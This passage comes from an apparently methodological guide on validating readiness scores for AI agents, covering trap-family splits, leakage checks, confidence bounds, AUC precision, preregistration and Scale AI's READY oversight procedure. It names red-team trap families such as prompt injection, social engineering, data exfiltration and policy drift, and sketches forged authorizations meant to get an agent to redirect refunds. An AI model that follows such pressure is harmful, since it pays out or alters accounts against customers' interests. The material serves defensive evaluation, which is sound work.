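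Bousetouane's package comes with 183 traps, and the number in each family varies from 11 to 24. The billing agent writes no code, so the company can drop the 12 traps about unsafe code and divide the other 171 like this:

| Family | Development | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 17 | 7 |
| Factuality | 15 | 7 |
| Prompt injection | 15 | 6 |
| Compliance | 14 | 6 |
| Data exfiltration | 11 | 5 |
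| Business logic | 10 | 4 |
| Tool misuse | 10 | 4 |
| Bias | 8 | 3 |
| Verbal abuse | 0 | 16 |
| Policy drift | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 71 |

The company splits eight families about 70 to 30 and holds out two others entirely, verbal abuse and policy drift (in which the tester gradually wears down a rule). It should choose the held-out families at random, to avoid picking easy ones, but only from those that development can do without. That rules out holding out tool misuse for an agent that can issue refunds.

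The exam then gives two results, one from the 42 traps in known families and one from the 29 in new families. The company should report them separately, since they support different claims. The table shows how many traps are available, and a ten-turn exam would use a small fraction of the 71.

The harness does not enforce this division. Its planner reserves at least 30% of turns for prompt injection and hallucination probes and includes at least two mandatory factuality traps. Two runs can easily draw the same traps, even with different random seeds. Adding a folder of private exam traps does not prevent this, because the harness merges them with the bundled traps. The team has to restrict the trap library for each run or compare the lists of traps afterwards. The team also can't hold out factuality as a family without changing the planner.

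The attack families also overlap. Each bundled trap includes an attack that combines several kinds of pressure, and the conductor may blend them further. A development session built on social engineering might therefore also wear down a policy over eight turns, even though the company meant to save that kind of pressure for the final test. Someone should check the development transcripts for attacks that belong to the held-out families.

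### Hidden tests in recent benchmarks

The bundled traps are public, so the people who build an agent, or the model inside it, may have seen them. Benchmark developers have the same problem, and many now keep some tests private. Most of these private tests are new cases of familiar kinds. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), for example, has 41 families of engineering problems and uses a secret random seed to generate one fresh case from each. All three agents tested scored at least as well on the fresh cases as on the public ones, so there was no sign that they had memorized answers. The comparison does not show how well they would do on a new family of problems.

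A gap between public and private results is harder to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 500 public and 500 private tasks that require tools. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half, with an average gap of 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones. A harder private half could explain a gap common to all models, but it explains the differences between developers less easily. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to look further rather than as proof of memorization, which is sensible given how few models it compared.

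The two halves may also contain different mixtures of cases. *Code4Scene* (2026) tests agents that write code to build three-dimensional scenes. Its public set has 45 outdoor scenes and 22 indoor ones, while its private set has 27 outdoor and 50 indoor. An agent that is better at outdoor scenes would score higher on the public set than on the private one, even if it had never seen the public scenes. Splitting each trap family between the halves in the same proportion avoids this.

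Keeping a test set secret also has limits. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests agents for discrimination, keeps an unpublished evaluation set and notes that this guards against contamination but not every form of gaming. Repeated results from a hidden set can reveal something about its contents, which is one reason to release few details. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate screens, runs its private test in-house and publishes only aggregate results.

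### When the agents must be new as well

If the team chose the score's weights to match which agents passed, it must validate the score on new agents as well as new turns. A good agent tends to pass one exam after another, so weights that happen to favor that agent will look right each time. The agent then corresponds to the patient in Saeb and colleagues' study, and the team must test the weights on agents that weren't used to fit them. If the team fixed the formula without looking at which agents passed, every agent in the study is a fair test of it.

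Bousetouane gives the four parts of the ProofAgent Index equal weights by default, so that study did not need to hold out configurations to check fitted weights. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) did fit weights in *MobileLLM-R2*, for a "readiness predictor" that estimates whether a language model early in its training has learned enough to become good at using tools later. Every 50,000 training steps, they took a copy of the model (a checkpoint), gave it a standard course of further training and measured how well it used tools. Then they fitted a formula that predicts this result from 21 measurements of the unfinished model. Twenty are benchmark scores, and the other is how much more often the model solves a problem in 16 attempts than in one.

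The researchers fitted the formula only on checkpoints from before step 500,000, froze it and applied it to later ones, where its predictions tracked the measured results. Testing on later checkpoints was important because, given the checkpoint spacing, there were at most about ten early checkpoints for 21 weights. A linear formula with more weights than cases can usually match the results exactly even if it has no predictive value. The researchers used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small and reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

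The later checkpoints came from the same training run, so the test supports using the formula to follow that run. The researchers then applied it to their full-scale run, which used their selected mixture of training data instead of the baseline mixture, a change the test had not covered.

Two agents with different configurations can also have a lot in common. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the early part of an agent's run whether it will complete its task. It holds out one agent at a time and fits the predictor on the others. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, however, the fitting data could still include the held-out agent's model in different software, or its software with a different model. *EarlyEval* therefore reports two stricter tests, one that removed every run with the same model and one that removed every run with the same software.

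In Bousetouane's grid, each model appears in four of the twelve configurations. Holding out one configuration would leave three with the same model in the fitting set. Holding out all four would avoid that overlap but leave only eight configurations for fitting, which is very few for estimating even four weights. A team with a dozen agents is therefore usually better off fixing the weights in advance.

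Choosing traps from the agents' results raises the same issue as fitting weights. Code4Scene aimed for a smaller set of cases that would predict an agent's average on the full set. To check an earlier selection, it removed one agent at a time, chose the cases again from the other agents' results, and compared the removed agent's average on those cases with its average on the full set. Leaving that agent in while choosing the cases would have made the prediction look more accurate than it was.

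A team that tunes the agent also needs separate turns for tuning. *VeRO* (2026) studies agents that improve other agents, and for one task it used 98 cases for improvement and 100 for the final test. It did not split the 98 further, so it chose the best version by results on the same cases used to improve it, and it acknowledges the risk of overfitting. The 100 test cases still measure the chosen version fairly, but that version may not have been the best one available.

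### Checking for leaks

*Leakage* happens when information about the exam reaches the score or the agent beforehand, by any route. It can happen even when the two lists of traps share no names.

Near-duplicate traps are the easiest kind to look for. Zhao and colleagues removed 2.3 million training documents that each shared a run of 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a benchmark question. To find near-duplicates within the training data, they converted each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removed documents whose similarity reached 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. A team can run both checks on trap files and on the messages the conductor sent. Many of those messages are too short for the 13-word test, and a similarity threshold chosen for long documents may not suit them, so the team should read the most similar pairs and set its own threshold.

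Neither method will reliably catch the same trick in two different stories. A forged memo that authorizes a refund and an invented phone call that authorizes a change of address may share hardly any words, but an instruction to ignore unverified authorizations defeats both. A person has to find such pairs by comparing how the traps work. Related traps should then all go on the same side of the split. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions on Thai law, goes further and puts only one item from each cluster of shared questions in its test set, so that no cluster counts more than once.

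The agent should have the same documents in development and in the exam, because they are part of the configuration. Suppose a development trap reveals that a paragraph about closing a dead customer's account is confusing, and the company rewrites it. If an exam trap depends on the same paragraph, passing it shows that the rewrite worked, but not that the agent can use the rest of the manual. The team should therefore group traps by the passage they depend on and put each group entirely in development or entirely in the exam.

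A worse leak occurs if someone saves exam transcripts or passing criteria in a folder that the agent can search. AgentFairBench's files include a *canary*, a distinctive string that should appear nowhere else. A team can put one in its own exam files and search the agent's instructions, documents and logs for it before the exam to find copies, though the search will miss paraphrases.

Some agents also keep notes between conversations. ProofAgent Harness can load a memory file from the agent's folder along with its instructions and documents. If a development session leaves a note that a man claiming to be a customer's son tried to redirect a refund, the agent starts the exam with a warning it wouldn't have with a real customer. The team should save the memory before testing begins and restore that copy before every session. If the agent will use memory once deployed, the saved copy should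 contain notes from ordinary use, not from tests.

Databases and user accounts need resetting too. Kapoor and colleagues found that WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an account can post, so posting tasks are more likely to fail when they run one after another. A team can test its reset procedure with a few spare sessions that belong to neither set. It runs them several times on a fresh installation and several times after a batch of development sessions and a reset. If the agent does consistently better or worse after the development sessions, something from them is still carrying over.

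## How many turns and agents the check needs

A separate set of test turns can still be too small to show anything. To qualify one agent, a team needs enough turns in that set to rule out an unacceptable failure rate. To validate a score, the team also needs enough agents, and enough turns per agent to tell good agents from bad ones.

### What a clean exam proves

Suppose the electricity company's agent completes a ten-turn exam without a failure. If the turns are independent and the agent fails each one with probability p, it gets through n turns cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean exam 5% of the time is

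p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes ten test turns without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 26%, so it might still fail about one turn in four.

| Clean turns | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of a clean exam for an agent that fails 5% of turns | Same, for an agent that fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5% | 55% |
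| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 299 | just under 1% | almost 0 | 5% |

The bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact version to published safety tests. A model that gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test, would have a bound of 0.57%. That result is informative about common failures but not rare ones, since a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still give none on the test 59% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the model fails on one prompt in 10,000. If the company is worried about failures that rare, limiting the refunds the agent can issue will probably help more than a longer test.

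The same calculation works when the agent fails some turns. The *lower confidence bound* on the success rate is one minus the upper bound on the failure rate, and the true success rate exceeds it with the stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues qualify an agent only if this bound reaches the target, because the observed rate can exceed the target by luck. An agent that passes 39 turns out of 40 has an observed success rate of 97.5%, but its lower bound is only 89%.

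A short exam that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. As the table shows, an agent that fails only 1% of turns has a 55% chance of completing 59 turns without a failure. The company could instead run 93 turns and allow one failure, or run 124 and allow two. Passing either exam still shows that the failure rate is below 5%, but the good agent passes the first 76% of the time and the second 87% of the time. Accepting lower confidence makes the exam shorter. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs that control simulated robots, uses 90% confidence and needs 45 episodes without a failure, or 77 with one, to show that the failure rate is below 5%.

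Many teams use a simpler error bar based on the normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this error bar shrinks to zero when an agent passes every turn, even if there were only ten. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that works better in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations with 15 to 100 test items. For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

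Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method used here too cautious for general use, but the caution is worthwhile when an agent fails no exam turns. After ten turns without a failure, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is 21%. Yet an agent that fails 22% of turns has an 8% chance of passing all ten, and a 95% bound should allow at most a 5% chance.

A bound on single turns can also be falsely reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If the agent fails 5% of turns, an attacker with 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes harder attacks that need several successes in order. In one of its examples, an agent attempting a four-step task fails all ten tests of each step. If a failure always sends the agent back to the start, these results show with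 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 single-step attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that bound for only ten attempts. A customer-service agent that remembers its concessions lets an attacker keep progress in much the same way.

### Turns from the same session

These bounds assume independent turns. Suppose instead that any two turns from the same session have correlation ρ, and let σ² be the variance of a single turn. The variance of the number of failures in a session of m turns is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, which is

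mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that interview several people from each neighborhood. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent turns that would produce an equally precise average. If 40 turns come from four sessions of ten, a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 21 effective turns, and 0.2 leaves about 14.

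Each turn added to a session helps less than the one before. A session of any length gives no more information than 1/ρ independent turns, which is five when ρ is 0.2. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same limit for asking one model to rate the same item repeatedly. Treating ten such ratings as independent typically made the standard error too small by a factor of 2.7.

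The correlation depends on how the turns are linked. In the session with the customer's son, a concession in turn 3 made a failure in turn 9 more likely. That one link raises the variance of the failure count by 26%, so the ten turns give about as much information as eight independent ones. Real conversations can have much stronger links. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) reports intervals for 24 correlations in counseling dialogues. Resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances made the intervals wider by a median factor of 1.7, as if there were only a third as many utterances. The factor ranged from 1.0 to 4.0, so the company should estimate the correlation from its own development sessions instead of using a figure from another study.

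Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for the exact bound, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Suppose an agent fails 5% of turns, with a correlation of 0.2 between turns in the same session, and its failure rate varies between sessions according to a beta distribution, as in the beta-binomial model Kaur recommends. The agent then completes a ten-turn session without failing 76% of the time, compared with 60% if turns were independent. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 11 clean sessions, or 110 turns. Multiplying the 59 turns needed under independence by the design effect of 2.8 would give about 165.

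A team that doesn't want to model the correlation can count sessions instead of turns. If 59 independent sessions have no failures, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of sessions contain one, however strongly the turns within a session depend on each other. Kaur treats adaptive testing this way, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial.

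### New traps, repeated runs and comparisons

Running each trap several times is a cheap way to get more turns, but a new trap usually adds more information. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the variance between tasks, σ_b², from the variance between runs of the same task, σ_w². The average over n tasks with T runs each has variance

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

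When the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so it is best to use as many tasks as possible. In the paper's example, σ_b² is five times σ_w² and there are 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running ten tasks 40 times each. The example somewhat exaggerates the advantage, since differences between tasks made up only 30% to 77% of the variance in the paper's tests of agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools. Adding tasks is still better than repeating them, whatever the ratio of σ_b² to σ_w².

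Repeats are useful once a team has run out of traps, or if it needs to know how an agent handles one particular trap. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response to a harmful prompt matched the majority verdict of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95% of the time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and results still varied at temperature 0, which should make a model's output repeatable.

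Repeated runs of one trap are correlated, like turns in a session, so Chatrath and colleagues keep all runs of a case together when computing the confidence bound. Ignoring this correlation can make standard errors much too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for language-model tests, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that account for repeated samples are more than three times the usual ones.

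Comparing two versions of an agent takes far more turns than showing that one is good enough. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure show that a model's failure rate is below 1%, but that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. Larger differences take fewer prompts to detect. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to see how soon a partial run would have identified the same agent as better as the full run did. It took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate apps, 25% in the customer-service benchmark tau-bench and 90% in SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software, so no single percentage suits every test. These shares would not guarantee the right result on new tasks, because Huang allowed a quarter of the comparisons to remain undecided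 and treated the full benchmark's result as correct.

### How noise hides a good score

If both the score and the exam are noisy, they may correlate only weakly even when the score measures exactly the right thing.

Take the earlier population of agents, with true failure rates that average 20% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of the true rates is 0.010. The noise in a single turn has variance p(1 − p), which averages 0.20 − (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.15 over these agents. The *reliability* of a failure rate measured on n independent turns is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

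reliability = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.15/n) = n / (n + 15).

Reliability is 0.625 for 25 turns and 0.40 for ten. Even if the score and the exam both measure the failure rate, the expected correlation between them is only √(0.625 × 0.40) = 0.50.

| Turns for the score | Turns for the exam | Reliability of the score | Reliability of the exam | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
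| 25 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 18 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Bousetouane used the 25 and ten turns in the second row. Splitting the same 35 turns about equally would raise the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.54, so a study with so few turns gains much more from adding turns than from changing the split. An exam of five turns is still a poor choice, because no score can predict a result that is mostly noise.

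The ceiling also depends on how much the agents' failure rates differ. If their standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, the correlation with 25 and ten turns would drop to 0.20. A team that validates its score on several nearly identical versions of one agent should therefore expect a weak result, even if the score is good.

The ceiling remains when the exam is reduced to PASS or FAIL. If more than two errors in the ten-turn exam count as a FAIL, and the agents' true failure rates follow a beta distribution, about a third of these agents fail. A score computed on 25 separate turns then has an expected AUC of about 0.75, lower than the 0.82 that a worthless score reached earlier by sharing turns with the exam.

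Psychologists correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the highest correlation the noise allows. If that maximum is 0.50, an observed correlation of 0.50 becomes 1. The correction is close to useless with few agents. With 12 agents, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.50 runs from about −0.10 to 0.83, and dividing the upper end by 0.50 gives 1.66, which is impossible for a correlation.

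Whole agent runs can be noisy too. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested coding agents on scientific tasks, running each configuration five times. On 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The reliability of a single run was 0.39, or 0.46 after the researchers excluded runs that made no genuine attempt. They used the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate the reliability of an average of n runs from that of a single run, r:

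nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

For five runs, the formula gives 0.76 and 0.81. It is the same formula as n/(n + 15) above, where a single turn has a reliability of only 0.0625. One of Wiedmann's runs unsurprisingly carries more information than one turn, because it is a complete task that can take 20 minutes.

### How many agents

More turns make each agent's result more precise, but the AUC also depends on which agents happen to be in the study. Hanley and McNeil, who explained the AUC as a comparison of pairs, gave a formula for its standard error. With F failing agents, P passing agents and an AUC of A,

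SE² = [A(1 − A) + (F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (P − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (FP),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The last two terms in the numerator are there because pairs that share an agent are not independent. Ten failing and ten passing agents make 100 pairs, but they are much less informative than 100 separate comparisons.

For an AUC of 0.80, the formula gives:

| Failing agents | Passing agents | Standard error |
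|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.045 |

With ten of each, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 1.00, so the score might be mediocre or nearly perfect. With 50 of each, it runs from 0.71 to 0.89. The first two rows both have 20 agents, but the uneven group gives a less precise estimate. A team can't choose how many agents will fail, so it should include some it expects to be near the borderline and some on either side.

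A hundred agents with 35 turns each would take 3,500 turns. Few companies have a hundred agents, but a company can make variants by combining different models, instructions and tools. The variants should resemble agents that someone might release. Adding a dozen hopeless ones would raise the AUC without showing that the score works for the close decisions the company needs it for. Variants that share a model may also fail on the same traps, in which case the formula overstates the result's precision.

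More agents can't make up for too few turns. In the example with 25 and ten turns, a study of very many agents would establish that the AUC is 0.75, but the team would still not know how much of the shortfall came from the score and how much from the short exam.

### Whether splitting wastes turns

Test turns cost money, and a team may object that reserving some for an exam makes its score less precise. For an agent with a failure rate of 20%, computing the score on 25 of 35 turns instead of all of them raises the standard error from 6.8 to 8.0 percentage points. This loss of precision is modest and lasts only for the validation study, since the team can use every turn for the score afterwards.

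The team can also recover some of the loss by swapping the two sets, a technique called *cross-fitting*. It computes the score on set A and the outcome on set B, then the score on B and the outcome on A, and averages the two AUCs. Every turn is used for both the score and the outcome, but never for both in the same comparison, so shared noise doesn't inflate either AUC.

Swapping the two sets of turns and averaging the results helps if the score and the outcome are different measures, for example if the score uses helpfulness grades and the outcome is PASS or FAIL. If both are plain failure rates, swapping adds nothing because their correlation is the same in either direction. Even when the measures differ, both results come from the same agents and turns, so averaging them helps less than doubling the number of turns. The swap also uses every turn to compute a score, so if the team changes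 the formula because of the result, it has no unseen turns left for testing the new one.

Repeated splits address a different problem, that any one division of the sessions may be lucky. With eight sessions per agent, there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. The team can compute the AUC for all 35 and average the results, so the answer depends less on one arbitrary choice. But the 35 results reuse the same data, so their spread is not a standard error, and the sample is still only 12 agents. To estimate the uncertainty, the team has to resample the agents and repeat the whole calculation each time.

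When the score and the outcome are the same measurement, the team can also use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full set of turns from the correlation between its halves, without comparing any turn with itself. In the example with 35 turns, two equal halves correlate at 0.54. Putting r = 0.54 and n = 2 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.70 for a score based on all 35 turns.

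None of these methods works for an agent that people have already adjusted. Suppose the company's engineers read the transcripts from set A and rewrite the agent's instructions. They can test the new agent on B, but they can't then swap the sets, because the agent already contains fixes for A. To swap them, a second team that had never seen A would have to start from the original agent and improve it using B. This would produce a different agent, and the average of the two results would measure the development process instead of the agent that the company plans to release. A program that tunes prompts automatically can do both runs, but the result has the same limitation. To qualify the released agent, the company needs fresh turns, and it should choose their number based on the failure rate it wants to rule out. To rule out a rate of 5%, it needs at least 59 independent turns, whether it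 used 25 or 2,500 in development.

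## Fixing the score and the pass rule before the exam

A team with plenty of fresh turns can still spoil its exam by changing the score, or the definition of a failure, after seeing the results. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers look much harder for flaws in the test when a favorite agent fails than when it passes. Each change may be reasonable in itself, but it lets the exam results shape the score they are supposed to check.

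During development the team can change whatever it likes. Before anyone sees an exam result, it has to settle eight things. Suppose the electricity company is validating its score on twelve versions of the billing agent, with 40 development turns and 20 exam turns for each. Its plan might look like this:

| Item | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Dimensions | Accuracy, task success, policy compliance, handling of personal data |
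| Weights | Equal |
| Threshold | Release at 80 out of 100 or above |
| Hard blocks | Score of zero after an unauthorized payment or a disclosure of another customer's data |
| Judge | One exact model version, with its prompt and settings |
| Failure rule | FAIL after one critical error or more than two ordinary errors in the 20 exam turns |
| Crashes and missing runs | Rerun once if the log shows that the test system crashed; otherwise count an ordinary error |
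| Analysis | AUC over all twelve versions; claim that the score predicts failure only if the 95% interval lies above 0.5 |

The company can mostly follow the list in order, since it has to choose the dimensions before it can weight them. But if it replaces the judge during development, it has to reset the threshold, because a new judge can change every score.

### How a late change lets the exam in

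Choosing the dimensions and weights after the exam can make the score look more predictive than it is. Suppose the four dimensions are unrelated to failure and to each other, and six of the twelve versions fail the exam. Each dimension then has an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.17. If the company computes all four AUCs after the exam and keeps the dimension with the highest one, that AUC will be about 0.68 on average, even though the dimension predicts nothing. Adjusting the weights as well could inflate the result further.

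Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can make a test look more accurate than it is. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated studies that used the same patients to choose a test's best cutoff and to measure its accuracy. The true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. (For a readiness score, these would be the share of failing agents below the threshold and the share of passing agents above it.) Both were measured at about 90% in studies of 40 patients and 86% in studies of 200. A company with twelve agents should expect a larger error than in the 40-patient studies.

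A hard block added after the exam can have an even larger effect. In the earlier example of five agents, the two that failed scored 52 and 74, and the AUC was 0.75. Suppose the exam transcripts show that the agent with 74 failed because it changed a customer's bank details without permission. The company then finds that the same agent changed a phone number without permission during development, and adds a hard block for any unauthorized change to an account. If no other agent had made such a change during development, only this agent's score drops to zero, and the AUC rises to 1. The block may well be a good idea, but the company wrote it to catch an agent it already knew had failed, so the new AUC doesn't show how well the score will work on the next agent.

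Even a setting that looks like a technical detail can change the judge's verdicts. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, gave language models 100 peer reviews from 2020, before powerful chatbots were widely available, and asked which ones an AI had written. With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none when it judged the reviews one at a time and 13 when it judged them in batches of ten. A team might switch to batches simply to save money, but if it switches after the exam, it can keep whichever set of verdicts agrees better with its score.

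The wording of the criteria should also be fixed before the exam. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) warns that criteria in ordinary language are easy to reword. The study locked its whole specification before collecting data, and its software stopped if a provider returned a model version other than the one specified. Providers can also ignore a setting without reporting an error, so *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) recommends testing how each provider treats every setting that matters.

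Small changes to the failure rule have large effects because exams are short. An agent that fails 10% of turns, independently, has a 32% chance of making more than two errors in 20 turns and a 13% chance of making more than three. Raising the limit from two errors to three after the exam would turn more than half of this agent's FAILs into PASSes. Three small errors in 20 turns may be acceptable, but the company could have decided that before the exam.

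Crashes cause similar trouble. If an agent makes two ordinary errors and times out on three other turns, it passes if the company drops the timeouts and fails if it counts them as errors. Researchers handle missing results in different ways. Thomas and colleagues, for example, reran each invalid output once, dropped it if it was invalid again, and discarded any model with more than half of its outputs invalid. Dropping invalid outputs suits a study of labels better than a test of an agent, since a customer who gets no answer has been let down. But a crash of the simulated customer database isn't the agent's fault.

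*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) therefore decides whether a run was valid before checking whether it passed. Its researchers had registered a rule allowing one attempt per run, but they repeated three runs after a checking program timed out before reading any test data. They recorded the rule as broken even though all 320 samples were valid.

That study also fixed in advance which sentences its paper could use for each possible result, which is a good way to settle the analysis. Without such a rule, the company might get a weak AUC for all twelve versions and then notice that the score works well for one model. Suppose the twelve versions use three models, with four versions each, and two of each model's four versions fail. A worthless score has a one-in-six chance of ranking a given model's versions perfectly, and a 42% chance of doing so for at least one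 of the three models.

### Sealing the plan

A team can prove later that it hasn't edited its plan by publishing a *hash*, a short code computed from the plan's file. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) published a hash of its rubrics, judge settings, sample and order of requests before collecting about 130,000 judgments.

A hash does not prove that nobody ran the exam first. Thomas and colleagues argue that preregistration protects studies of language models poorly because anyone can try out a released model before registering a plan. They propose committing to run the study on the first suitable model released after registration. In their test with peer reviews, 23 combinations of model and settings wrongly labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, and in 17 of these the next model did not repeat the false result. The electricity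 company can't use this method directly, because a new model would make a different agent. It can get much the same protection by having someone outside the team write the exam traps and withhold them until the team has sealed the plan.

Sometimes a team finds a real mistake after the exam. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) added a second program for reading models' answers after finding that the original missed some valid ones. It applied the new program to every model, labeled it as a late addition and reported the results from both programs. Mistakes found earlier are less of a problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) amended its plan once, after an outside review but before computing any of the statistics the plan covered.

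### READY's procedure

READY, which Scale AI published in September 2026, qualifies agents rather than validating a score, but it is a practical example of a frozen rule. The rule determines which of an agent's answers a person should check.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 cases, made by applying each of 25 questions about hospital records, developed with clinicians, to 30 patients. One question asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record and gives one of four answers: yes, no, data missing, or medically ambiguous. It also states how confident it is.

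For READY, Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 configurations on all 750 cases and split the cases once, at random, into 375 for development and 375 for the exam. Every configuration had the same split. The rule, which they call an oversight policy, accepts an answer if the agent's stated confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. If the agent keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and people get a share h of the rest right, the reliability of the whole system is

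R = ca + (1 − c)h.

The researchers did not have people review the cases the agents sent on. They assumed that h is 0.9.

For a given target, they chose the threshold that sent the fewest development cases to a person while keeping R at least five percentage points above the target. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the exam cases. A configuration qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on R reached the target, without the five-point margin. The plan also sent runs with missing data to a person first. There were eight of these, seven with no stated confidence and one that produced no report.

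These are some of the results for a target of 76%, where the last column gives the lowest success rate for human review at which the frozen rule would still qualify:

| Configuration | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified | Review success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes | 67.7% |
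| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | Yes | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No | None suffices |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review | 76.0% |

Fifteen of the 16 configurations qualified, including Gemini-3.1-Pro. It used only five different confidence values, and on the development cases only a threshold that sent everything to review met the requirement. Its 90% is the reviewers' assumed success rate, so none of its own exam answers affected the result.

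*Introducing READY* (Xue, Chatrath and Zhu) highlights the comparison between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Working alone, they were right on 72.5% and 72.8% of the development cases, yet GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Sonnet's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But the share of cases reviewed at a single target is only a rough guide to how informative a model's confidence is. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had equal accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to a person and MiniMax 33.9%. No threshold gave Qwen a reliability close to the target, so it had to use one that gave far more than required.

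### An estimate above the target is not enough

GLM-5.2 shows the difference between a point estimate and a qualified claim. The published figures imply that it kept 334 exam cases and got 249 of them right. The other 41 went to a person, so the estimate is

(249 + 0.9 × 41) / 375 = 76.2%.

This is just above the target, but 249 right answers out of 334 are also quite likely if the true rate is a few points lower. The lower bound on that rate is about 70.3%, which gives 72.5% in the formula for R. If a configuration's true reliability is barely below the target, its estimate will still reach the target about half the time, while its lower bound will do so at most about 5% of the time.

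Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for 31 targets with each of the 16 configurations, producing 496 frozen policies. With the five-point margin, 95% of the policies qualified, compared with only 46% without it. They explain the margin as a way to absorb selection bias, but it also helps cover the gap between the estimate and its lower bound. At the 76% target, that gap was 2.3 to 3.7 points for every configuration that kept any cases, so a threshold chosen to just reach the target would usually fail even without selection bias.

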